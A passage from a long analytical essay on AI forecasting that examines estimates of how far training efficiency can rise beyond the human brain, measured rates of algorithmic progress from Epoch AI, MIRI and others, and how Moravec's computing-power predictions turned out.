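| Better data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 | guess |
| No biological constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 | guess |
| Going beyond human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | IQ scores |
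| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 | guess |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | guess |
| All seven | | 4 to 14 | |

### Three rough calculations and four guesses

Davidson later explained that he arrived at the ranges by asking people with relevant expertise how learning could become more efficient than the brain's and how large they guessed each gain would be, then having others review the results. Readers can roughly follow the reasoning behind the ranges for the amount of data, its relevance and human variation, but the other four ranges are guesses. Together, those four contribute 2 orders of magnitude at the low end and 7 at the high end, half of the total in each case.

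The range for relevance is based on the number of hours in a day. An expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day learning things that help with the job, and a machine could do so for all 24, three times as many. A tenfold gain would mean the expert averaged only 2.4 hours a day, which is plausible because people also spend time on subjects like poetry and history.

One reader doubted that better schooling could save so much, arguing that children spend at least a tenth of their first decade working out how the world behaves and that evolution has already made the first years of this learning very efficient. If one year of a 32-year upbringing can't be shortened, better teaching can reduce the computation needed for the same ability at most 32-fold. The reply was that this objection doesn't apply to the largest item on the list, the shortage of data.

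Better data means better teaching material. A good, well-prepared teacher can save students a lot of time, and AI systems could assemble even better material, including demonstrations of work beyond any person's ability. Another reader pointed out that much recent progress came from training on web text, which was a one-time gain. Davidson agreed that the treatment of data is one of the model's biggest weaknesses, but added that web text is poorly suited to teaching practical tasks, so material written for the purpose might work much better.

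The biological constraints are mostly about wiring. Signals travel slowly through the brain, which limits how closely distant regions can work together. Unlike a transformer, a brain can't use the same connection strengths in many places at once. Synapses also adjust using only local information, whereas standard training adjusts each of a model's parameters according to its effect on the final error. But AI chips have their own constraints, such as slow memory access, and the brain has the advantage that its hardware and learning method evolved together. Davidson and Houlden say it is hard to know how much all this matters, and suggest a factor of 3 to 100.

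To estimate the room for improvement from human variation, they equate a doubling of the computation in a human upbringing with about 30 IQ points. They think that combining the best mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise IQ by over 100 points. A gain of 100 points corresponds to 3.3 doublings, or ten times the computation. The low end of their range, a factor of three, corresponds to about 48 points. But IQ scores only rank people, and roughly one person in 75 billion would score 100 points above average, so nobody can check what such a score would mean.

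The case for better learning rules is that evolution searches blindly and often misses good designs. For example, a giraffe has a nerve that runs down its neck and back up again, ending close to where it began. The genome also limits how complicated the brain's learning method can be, while AI systems could write much longer programs. In the extreme case, they could write knowledge directly into a system instead of having the system learn it. This would reduce training computation, but writing the knowledge down would itself take work.

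People coordinate through language, which is slow and loses information, whereas copies of an AI system could exchange internal states directly. This would let a large team achieve more, but it wouldn't reduce the computation needed to train each member, so it's odd to count it as training efficiency.

Several of these gains overlap. Carefully chosen teaching material is both more relevant and of higher quality, and a rule that adjusts distant connections together is a better learning rule that also avoids a biological constraint.

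### Does the brain have too little data?

The largest item comes from applying the Chinchilla scaling law to the brain. Davidson and Houlden treat each of the brain's roughly 1e14 synapses as a parameter and count one data point per second for 30 years, or about 1e9 in total. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a model of that size should be trained on 2e15 data points, which would take 63 million years at one per second. If the law holds for brains, a smaller learner with more data could do equally well with much less computation.

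In the 2022 version of the formula, with 1e14 parameters and 1e9 data points, the brain's limited size adds only 0.007 to the loss, while its limited data adds 1.24. The model that reaches the same loss with the least compute has about 250 million parameters and trains on 8 billion tokens, which takes 1.3e19 FLOP. That is 78,000 times less than the usual estimate of 1e24 FLOP for a human upbringing, or 4.9 orders of magnitude. Tamay Besiroglu, who had led the 2024 check of the formula, wrote code for the same comparison and got 4.5 orders of magnitude.

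Taken literally, this estimate can't be right. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had six times as many parameters as the model that supposedly matches an adult brain. A brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s performs 1.3e19 FLOP in under four hours.

The formula's constants describe text and one type of model, so a defender could argue that only the imbalance between synapses and experience matters. On that view, the size of the gain depends on what counts as a data point, and one per second is an arbitrary choice. The next table varies that rate but keeps the brain's computation at 1e24 FLOP, because that figure comes from a separate estimate.

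| Data points per second | Computation for an equally good model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3e19 FLOP | 78,000-fold |
| 10 | 8e20 FLOP | 1,200-fold |
| 100 | 5e22 FLOP | 19-fold |
| 1,000 | 3e24 FLOP | none |

The published range of 10 to 100,000 therefore corresponds to roughly one to a hundred data points per second. The eyes alone send the brain about 10 million bits per second. If the useful part of that is a thousand data points per second, the formula gives no gain.

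People also learn language from thousands of times fewer words than models do, so the brain doesn't follow this formula with these constants. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance for a brain might be very different. Their biological argument is more persuasive than the formula. Animals don't live for thousands of years, so evolution couldn't have given the brain that much experience even if that would have been a better use of its computation. This makes some gain from more data likely, but it doesn't show whether the gain is tenfold or 100,000-fold.

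### From 14 orders of magnitude to 10

The seven ranges add up to between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and that they might have counted some gains twice, so they lowered the top of the range to 10. They left the bottom at 4, although double counting would affect that end too.

The first version of the paper gave the upper end of the summed ranges as 12 orders of magnitude. A reader added the ranges again and got 14. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the final figure of 10, so the deduction for double counting and implausibility grew from two to four without any new argument about either.

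The same reader didn't find 14 so extreme, since the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas this estimate starts from the brain. He drew a comparison with energy efficiency instead, estimating that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than Landauer's limit allows.

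To get from the brain back to AI, the paper adds its gap of four orders of magnitude between human learning and the first system able to take over AI research, and allows two orders either way:

2 to 6 (up to human learning) + 4 to 10 (beyond it) = 6 to 16 orders of magnitude

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the paper also describes this distance as 6 to 16 years of AI progress.

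Forethought's rough note on physical limits, the source of the trillionfold figure, uses the same list but starts with a gap to the brain of five orders of magnitude. The text released in February 2025 adds 4 to 12 orders for the room beyond the brain, for a total of 9 to 17 and a midpoint of 13. With the August paper's range of 4 to 10, the total is 9 to 15 and the midpoint is 12, or a factor of a trillion. With the full sum of 4 to 14, the total would be 9 to 19 and the midpoint 14. The headline figure therefore varies by up to a hundredfold depending on where the top of the range is cut off.

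In its February text, Forethought estimates that software could provide 13 of the 24 orders of magnitude AI could gain. Better chips would provide 6, and making more of them with energy available on Earth would provide 5. Capturing all the sun's energy would add another 9 to the total.

### How uncertain is the sum?

Adding up all the low ends and all the high ends makes sense only if every guess errs in the same direction. Suppose instead that the seven gains vary independently, and that within each range every order of magnitude is equally likely. The average of each gain is then the middle of its range, and its variance is the square of the range's width divided by 12:

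average = 3 + 0.75 + 1.5 + 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 + 0.75 = 9

variance = (4² + 0.5² + 2² + 1.5² + 0.5² + 1² + 0.5²) ÷ 12 = 2

The standard deviation is the square root of 2, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude. The total would be between 6.7 and 11.3 nine times out of ten, and would exceed 12 about once in a hundred.

The calculation for the shortage of data is the least convincing on the list, but it contributes 16 of the 24 in the variance sum, or two thirds of the uncertainty. The other six gains alone would average 6 orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of only 0.8.

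If all seven guesses err together, the total is equally likely to fall anywhere from 4 to 14, and the standard deviation doubles to 2.9. The errors are probably partly correlated, because the guesses came from one set of interviews and someone who is optimistic about learning rules is likely to be optimistic about data as well. Using the whole range is therefore reasonable. Lowering the top to 10 is harder to justify, because it moves the middle from 9 to 7 and excludes about a quarter of the outcomes if the gains are independent, or 40% if they err together.

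None of the ranges allows for an improvement that turns out not to work. Six of them start at a threefold gain, and these six minimums multiply to nearly three orders of magnitude. If all seven ranges started at no gain, the average would fall from 9 to 7 orders of magnitude. This is the middle of the range Davidson and Houlden use, so their lower figure may be sensible even if their reason for it is weak.

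All these calculations take the ranges as given. A critic asked why better learning rules should be worth 3 to 30 and not 300, or 3 million, since the known limits of physics hardly restrict the answer. Davidson conceded the point and described this item as an especially ungrounded catch-all for every other possible improvement. He had included it because a reviewer pointed out that such improvements might exist, and leaving them out would have made the estimate too low. He also agreed that a much wider range would be reasonable, and thought that a week of research and interviews could improve the estimate substantially.

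The critic worried mainly that a simulation with probability distributions would make readers think the forecast rested on more evidence than it did. Davidson replied that the simulation was only four lines of code and that spelling out the assumptions lets others change them. But he removed the word "exactly" from a description of the paper's aim and added warnings that the limit involves a fair amount of guesswork.

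He also defended the list as evidence, because the interviews could have turned up no large improvements on the brain but turned up several. This is a fair reason to believe the brain isn't the best possible learner, but it gives little indication of how much better a learner could be. People can easily name ways to improve a system without knowing how much each would help, and nobody has built a general learner that demonstrates any of these gains over the brain.

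### A much lower ceiling

*GATE*, Epoch AI's economic model, lets users set the limit of software efficiency only between 1.7 and 8 orders of magnitude. The March 2025 version of the paper gives inconsistent defaults for this limit, 100,000 times the 2025 level in the text and 10,000 times in the table of parameters. Either figure could be a mistake, but both are far below the ten and twelve orders of magnitude that the paper's arguments from ImageNet and the brain suggest.

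The paper's third argument extends past progress, which gives a probable minimum for the distance to the limit, not an estimate of it. Efficiency has grown by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or roughly four orders since 2014, and *GATE* gives a better than even chance that it will grow by four more. If those odds are right, the limit is more likely than not at least four orders away, and it could be much further. Setting the default to four makes this probable minimum the maximum. The ImageNet argument overestimates the distance, since its figure of ten orders falls to 4.4 when calculated from the number of photographs instead of the number of categories.

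Even the top of *GATE*'s range, 8 orders of magnitude, is below the middle of Forethought's range of 6 to 16. The disagreement is larger than these figures suggest, because *GATE* measures from 2025 while Forethought measures from a later date, when software progress would already have covered some of the distance. The difference is partly due to definitions, since *GATE* describes its maximum as the limit of the current deep learning paradigm, whereas Forethought's list includes learning methods that nobody has invented.

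### What the ceiling does to a forecast

The distance to the limit matters only moderately if research continues at a steady pace. Suppose software would improve by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year with no ceiling at all. *GATE* multiplies that rate by the share of the distance still left, so after t years a ceiling of L orders of magnitude allows a gain of

L × (1 − e^(−0.4t/L)).

Over ten years, the result is:

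| Ceiling, in orders of magnitude | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|
| 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 3.4 |
| None | 4.0 |

Raising the ceiling from 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, a factor of 100 million, makes software only about eight times better after ten years.

The limit can matter far more when AI systems do the research, because each improvement then produces better researchers. In Forethought's simulation, progress speeds up while r, the return on research effort, is above 1, and r falls evenly to zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.7 and the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away, r falls by 0.17 per order and drops below 1 after 4.1 orders. If the limit is 4 orders away, r drops below 1 after 1.65 orders.

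How much progress speeds up before it begins to slow also depends on the starting value of r. The table uses the simulation's rule that speed doubles 0.3 × (1 − 1/r) times with each doubling of software, and its assumption of four doublings per order of magnitude. Each cell gives the number of orders of magnitude before progress begins to slow, then the top speed as a multiple of the speed just after AI systems take over the research.

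| Starting value of r | Limit 4 orders away | Limit 10 orders away | Limit 16 orders away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.7 orders, 1.05 times | 1.7 orders, 1.1 times | 2.7 orders, 1.2 times |
| 1.7 | 1.65 orders, 1.4 times | 4.1 orders, 2.3 times | 6.6 orders, 3.8 times |
| 3.6 | 2.9 orders, 3.4 times | 7.2 orders, 21 times | 11.6 orders, 130 times |

When r starts at 1.2, Forethought's median, the feedback hardly increases the speed, whatever the limit. Most of the acceleration comes from the initial jump when AI systems take over, which has a median of eightfold. A distant limit leads to extreme speeds only if r also starts high. This fits the results of Davidson's rerun of the simulation with up to 16 orders of magnitude beyond human learning instead of 10. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of more than ten years rose from roughly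 15% to roughly 25%.

The median of 1.2 itself depends on how far away the limit is. Davidson and Houlden first arrived at 1.7, then assumed that software was 10 orders of magnitude from its limit and would use up 3 of them by 2030, which lowered r by about 0.5. If the limit had been only 4 orders away, the same step would have lowered r to 0.4, and progress would have slowed from the start. In a variant of the simulation that begins with today's AI, they put the limit 14 orders away, which would have lowered r only to 1.3 in the same step. Using 10 in one place and 14 in the other has little effect on their result, but a much closer limit would make acceleration less likely in two ways, by lowering r at the start and by making it fall faster afterwards.

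The shape of r's decline is also a guess. The paper notes that r could fall sharply while software is still far from the limit, if further gains require huge experiments, or could stay about the same until software is within one order of magnitude of it. If r starts at 1.7 and the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away, the second pattern would keep progress accelerating for about 9 orders instead of 4.

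Research could also slow for reasons unrelated to how good software can become. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the possibility that researchers can't fully make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. It uses a standard economic formula in which research output depends on labour and computation, and a parameter ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is below zero and the stock of chips stays fixed, output has a maximum however many AI researchers there are. At ρ = −0.2, with equal weight on labour and computation, the maximum is 32 times the starting output. Multiplying the labour by 900, as Forethought assumes AI systems would do when they take over research, would raise output about tenfold. Forethought's simulation sets ρ at zero, so it has no maximum of this kind.

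Phil Trammell makes a similar point about labour in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI. Even millions of AI researchers would have to divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results, and Trammell argues that models of self-improving AI leave out how well the researchers could do this. If either bottleneck is severe, progress could slow long before software gets near its limit, and a forecaster would gain little from knowing whether that limit is 4 or 16 orders of magnitude away.

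## Measured gains in training efficiency

Forecasters can measure how much training efficiency has already risen, but they can only guess how much further it can rise. Published rates of improvement range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, partly because researchers count different things.

### Four ways to measure the rate

The most direct method is to measure how little computation newer models need to match an old model's score. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, whose 2012 ImageNet results drew many researchers to deep learning. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law gave an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

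The measured gain depends partly on how wasteful the old model's training was. AlexNet's developers went through the training photographs about 90 times, and if they had stopped after 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The gain also depends on the method of measurement. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* fitted a formula to a hundred ImageNet models and found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling computation every nine months, or increasing it 2.5-fold a year. Measuring progress against a fixed and fairly low target may miss improvements that mainly help more accurate models.

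Retraining hundreds of language models would be very expensive, so Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI used published results in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a scaling law with a time term to models from 2012 to 2023. In outline, the formula is

loss = E + A/(g^t × N)^a + B/(h^t × D)^b

where t is the number of years since the start, N is the model's size and D is the amount of data. The constants g and h are the yearly gains. If g is 2, a model performs like one twice its size from the year before. The fit implied that the computation needed for a given loss fell about 3-fold a year. After an update to the data, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

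This method assumes all developers have equally good techniques at any given time. But those with the most chips may also have the best techniques, and the formula can't easily separate the two advantages. Parker Whitfill, who raised this objection, calculated that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Ho later called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay on software progress.

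Loss is also a poor guide to what recent models can do, and most tests of ability become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 tests into one scale. It gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, using the values that best predict 1,324 published scores. A model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

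The next step was to subtract the effect of larger training runs. Meta's Llama models come in families whose members differ in size but share a training method, so differences within a family show what extra computation buys. Ho and colleagues used the formula

capability = k × ln(training computation) + b

and found an average k of 0.168 across three families. After allowing for computation, the leading models still gained 0.297 units a year. That is worth e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times as much computation.

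The estimate depends heavily on k. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is equivalent to using 190 times as much computation with the value from Llama 2 (0.20), and 6,300 times as much with the value from Llama 3.1 (0.12). The lower value gives a larger estimate because it means that extra computation adds less capability, so more of it is needed to match a given improvement. Across the three families, the confidence intervals for the yearly gain range from no gain to 50-fold. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7-fold a year, and an ordinary regression gives 20-fold.

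Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, wrote the institute's post on catch-up progress. For each level on an index of benchmark scores, he looked for models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their computation over time. The median fall in computation across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his judgement of each level was about 60-fold.

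Such lines often rest on a few models, and one level produced a rate of 30,000-fold. In an even more extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, that is a rate of 5^12, or 244 million-fold, a year. Scher didn't take his averages literally either, and expected a gain of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

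One reader suspected that inefficient models such as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 had made the starting points too high. Scher excluded both, which lowered the average from 57-fold to 44-fold but left the median unchanged. Reasoning models are harder to account for because they shift some compute from training to inference.

| Study | Models | Gain per year | What the rate includes |
|---|---|---|---|
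| Hernandez and Brown | images, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | network design and training method |
| Ho (2024) | language, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | initial training, including better data |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | language, 2023–2025 | 6-fold | better data and some later training; known distilled models excluded |
| MIRI | language, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | better data, later training and distillation |

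The ImageNet and MIRI studies hold a past achievement fixed, so they measure catch-up progress. The other two estimate how far the whole curve of performance against computation has moved. Catch-up should be faster, since a later developer knows that the capability is possible and can train on a larger model's outputs. Tracing the models trained with the least computation counts only the small model's training and leaves out the larger model's. This is useful to a regulator who wants to know how soon others could copy an existing system, but it exaggerates how much more a developer at the frontier could do with the same chips.

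### Which improvements produced the gain?

The fitted formulas estimate the total efficiency gain but don't identify the improvements that produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the total from individual improvements. They started from the 2024 study's estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

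One study took a transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Rescaling signals before each layer instead of after it reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.87. A modern optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67 compared with plain gradient descent. A newer way of marking word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, which shapes each artificial neuron's response, by 1.17. Changing how the size of the training steps varies over a run made less than 5% difference.

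These gains don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues put four older components into one model, multiplying their separate effects suggested it would need 3.55 times as much computation, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. The older components apparently worked better with one another than with modern ones. Forecasters who multiply separate improvements to estimate how much more efficient than human learning AI could become may therefore overestimate it.

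The whole change from an LSTM to a modern transformer cut the training compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Gundlach's team took figures from other studies for improvements they couldn't test: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each word), 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplied together, the four gains came to about 76-fold. The total they wanted to explain was nearly 300 times larger.

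The missing gains appeared when they varied the amount of computation. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to each, with C as the training computation:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

Modern transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as computation grows because its exponent is larger. Setting the two losses equal gives the computation an LSTM would need to match the transformer.

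| Transformer's training computation | LSTM's computation for the same loss | Transformer's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1e15 FLOP | 6e15 FLOP | 6-fold |
| 1e18 FLOP | 9e19 FLOP | 90-fold |
| 1e20 FLOP | 5e22 FLOP | 540-fold |
| 1e22 FLOP | 3e25 FLOP | 3,200-fold |

The efficiency advantage grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in computation. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a leading training run in 2023 used 1.3e22 FLOP. At that scale, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the move from LSTMs to early transformers, a 3.7-fold gain to Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data, and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else. These multiply to a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and Chinchilla for 16%.

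Their total is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, a gap that might come from better data, untested innovations or errors in either figure. The annual rates are closer, averaging 2.1-fold for the smaller total and 2.5-fold for the larger.

However, the LSTM experiments stopped below 1e17 FLOP, and their results are extrapolated to a run five orders of magnitude larger. If the difference between the two exponents is off by 25% in either direction, and the curves still match the measurements at 1e16 FLOP, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930. Researchers may also never have found the best settings for large LSTMs, because they stopped working on them once transformers became dominant. The experiments are strong evidence that the advantage grows with scale, but they don't establish how large it is at the frontier.

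### An inefficiency that experts missed

Chinchilla's gain came from correcting a mistaken rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had published the rule in 2020. Under it, a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

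For Chinchilla's budget of about 6e23 FLOP, the old rule gives roughly 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens, but DeepMind used 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for the wasted computation, based on the 2022 version of the Chinchilla scaling law. The table shows how many times more computation a developer would use by following the 2020 rule exactly.

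| Size of training run | Computation used, relative to the best split |
|---|---|
| 1e19 FLOP | 1.0 times |
| 1e21 FLOP | 1.8 times |
| 1.3e22 FLOP | 3.7 times |
| 1e23 FLOP | 7 times |
| 1e24 FLOP | 18 times |

At 1e19 FLOP the old rule was almost perfect, so researchers running small experiments had little reason to doubt it. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the error lasted because it hardly mattered until training runs became very large, and because finding it took many expensive runs. He adds that researchers found it fairly soon after it began to matter.

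Skilled researchers at well-funded companies can therefore overlook a large inefficiency in something as basic as a model's size. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, writes more generally in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also need the most computation to find and test. Some could even make small models worse, and researchers would probably drop those early. A field that has run out of obvious improvements may still be far from its limit, though the Chinchilla case doesn't show how many similar errors remain.

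### Effective compute depends on the reference

Effective compute counts efficiency gains as extra computation. It works well as a unit if an improvement gives every run the same gain, but if the gain grows with scale, the amount of effective compute depends on which old method is the reference.

Suppose a developer trains a modern transformer with 1e18 FLOP and later trains another with 1e22, using the same methods. The fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need 9e19 FLOP to match the first and 3e25 to match the second. Effective compute has therefore grown by 5.5 orders of magnitude relative to LSTMs, of which 4 come from physical computation and 1.5 look like algorithmic progress. It has grown by only 4 orders of magnitude relative to transformers, all from physical computation, which implies no algorithmic progress.

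Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models would appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so their growth rate is zero. Both figures are correct, but only the second shows that the methods did not change. An estimate that software could improve by 12 orders of magnitude is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reference method and the size of the training run.

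Developers with small budgets have gained much less than the headline rates imply. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms may have improved training efficiency only about 20-fold over a decade for training runs of 1e16 FLOP, less than their 32-fold figure for better hardware. Measured software progress could slow if training runs stopped growing, even with the same research effort.

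Forecasts of self-improving AI usually credit gains in software to research effort. In Epoch AI's essay, Ho thinks software has improved about tenfold a year, rather than the threefold that many of these forecasts assume. That change alone would roughly double r, the return on research effort. But if much of the gain came from larger training runs, researchers deserve less of the credit and r should be lower. On balance, he came to think a software intelligence explosion less likely than he had before, though he allows that AI researchers might find improvements that work without more computation.

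### How much of the progress is algorithmic?

Byrnes argues that people have misunderstood the fast rates. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he estimates that better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes a 2- to 3-fold gain to mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5-fold to the smaller changes that Gundlach's team examined, and perhaps another 2-fold to those the team left out.

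Byrnes contrasts this with a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the rate is about 4-fold a year, which would be 16,000-fold over seven years. He suspects that some of this is double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their rated speed. It buys more, and the connections between them reduce this to 40%, until engineers restore it to 60%. The engineers have made the system 1.5 times faster, but the company has only recovered the computation it paid for. Such work also has a ceiling, because chips can't exceed 100% of their rated speed and a number can't take up less than one bit.

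As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests how the 600-fold saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. The split is a guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models. But the total is a real saving at a fixed level of ability, and it includes gains from better data.

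Ho's essay came out about two weeks after Byrnes revised his. It doesn't mention Byrnes, but it covers much of the same evidence and accepts a good part of his argument. Ho agrees that the study he led in 2024 may have credited a stream of new algorithms with gains that came from better data and from larger training runs of a few designs whose benefits depend on scale. He also finds one implication of his own preferred rate, a tenfold gain each year, hard to believe. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a million-fold difference in efficiency between two models whose designs look fairly similar.

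He still estimates the rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. One reason is that Gundlach's experiments left out later training and relied on other studies for data. Another is that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and an advantage that grows with scale can't explain that improvement. Developers now spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments where models learn by trial and error.

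Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Byrnes's 30% covers only learning algorithms and Ho's tenfold covers everything that makes training more efficient. Nanochat shows that the estimates also differ on the actual rate of progress. A tenfold yearly gain would have cut the cost of matching GPT-2 by a factor of 10 million in seven years, even without savings on hardware, and nanochat's reduction was smaller than that. A later and larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also implies a slower rate than Ho's central guess. It used about as much computation for initial training as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, which Epoch AI converts to a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Rates near tenfold are more plausible for recent models that depend heavily on training after the initial stage, where public data are also scarcest.

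### What a rate says about the distance left

Knowing the exact rate of efficiency gains wouldn't be enough to work out how far away the limit is. On *GATE*'s curve for steady research, software closes a fixed share k of the remaining distance each year, measured in orders of magnitude. The same rate therefore fits a distant limit with a small k or a nearer one with a larger k.

If training efficiency improved exactly 22,000-fold (4.3 orders of magnitude) between 2012 and 2023, as estimated, that gain is consistent with a limit 4 orders of magnitude beyond the 2023 level or one 14 orders beyond it. The remaining gap, measured in orders of magnitude, would have shrunk at a continuous rate k of 6.7% a year in the first case and 2.5% in the second.

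| | Limit 4 orders beyond 2023 | Limit 14 orders beyond 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per year in 2012 | 3.6-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Total gain by mid-2017 | 370-fold | 210-fold |
| Total gain by 2023 | 22,000-fold | 22,000-fold |
| Gain per year in 2023 | 1.9-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Gain per year in 2028 | 1.6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Gain per year in 2033 | 1.4-fold | 1.9-fold |

The two limits differ by a factor of 10 billion, but the curves differ by less than a factor of two at the midpoint of the record. The 2024 study's confidence interval for a single year is 1.5-fold to 64-fold, so its data are too imprecise to distinguish the curves.

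The difference between the two limits would show up later, in how soon progress slows. The yearly gain in orders of magnitude would halve in about ten years with the nearer limit and in 28 years with the remote one. Researchers would have to repeat the same measurement for years to detect this slowdown, using the same reference method and the same size of training run. The 3-fold rate from 2024 and MIRI's 16-fold rate from 2025 don't show an acceleration, because the two studies counted different things.

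Measured efficiency gains could slow while software is still far from its limit, because the largest known gains depend on scale and chips or power could run short. Gains might also continue at full speed until software is close to its limit. If they do begin to slow, a new approach can speed them up again.

The capability of leading models may have begun rising faster in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that a forecast made that September from the earlier trend would have slightly underestimated the next year's models, probably because of the rise of reasoning models. Their test for sudden changes showed capability rising by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, though this change came several months before reasoning models took off. The test isn't very reliable, since it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. It also measures capability, which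 rises with larger training runs as well as with better software. Still, neither curve in the table predicts an acceleration.

There is less evidence from 2026. The four main rates come from models released no later than 2025, so they can't show whether progress slowed in 2026. Ho's observation in February that models had kept improving without much more training computation suggests that it had not slowed by then. Nanochat extends the record for small models into 2026, but an average over seven years can't show whether the rate fell during that time. GPT-6 Astra's lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index doesn't show whether progress slowed either, because a higher score can come from a larger training run, better data or a better algorithm. To separate these, researchers need to know how much computation each model used, which developers often keep secret.

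## Forecasts based on the distance to the brain, and how they turned out

Dividing the distance to a target by the speed of progress gives a date. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in the 1970s to predict when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI. In 2020 Cotra extended the method to include the computation needed for training and the gains from better algorithms. Enough time has passed to compare many of the assumptions in both forecasts with what happened.

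### Moravec's predictions

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec compared human vision with the PDP-10, a computer that many AI laboratories used at the time. He estimated that the visual system carries out 10,000 simple filtering operations a second, each on an image of a million pixels. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was too slow by a factor of

10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million.

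He reduced this to about 100,000, because a program doesn't have to apply every operation to every part of an image. He made a separate estimate for the whole brain, based on 40 billion neurons that can each switch a thousand times a second. That made the brain about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, and he used this figure in his forecast.

Moravec expected computers to catch up in about 1986. He thought that a million dollars already bought a thousand machines nearly as powerful as a PDP-10, and that costs would fall a thousandfold in ten years, although they had been falling only a hundredfold per decade. In fact, one such machine still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. If computing power instead doubles every two years, a factor of a million takes 40 years and a factor of 1.6 million takes 41, so computers would have caught up in 2016 or 2017. That date looks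 impressive now, since computer vision improved rapidly after AlexNet's success in 2012.

Moravec made further predictions in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) and *The Universal Robot* (1991). *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) describes how his dates had changed. In the table, "brain-scale power" means a million PDP-10s, or about 1e12 operations a second.

| Year | Prediction | Due | Outcome |
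|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Brain-scale power for $1 million | 1986 | Missed by a factor of at least 10,000 |
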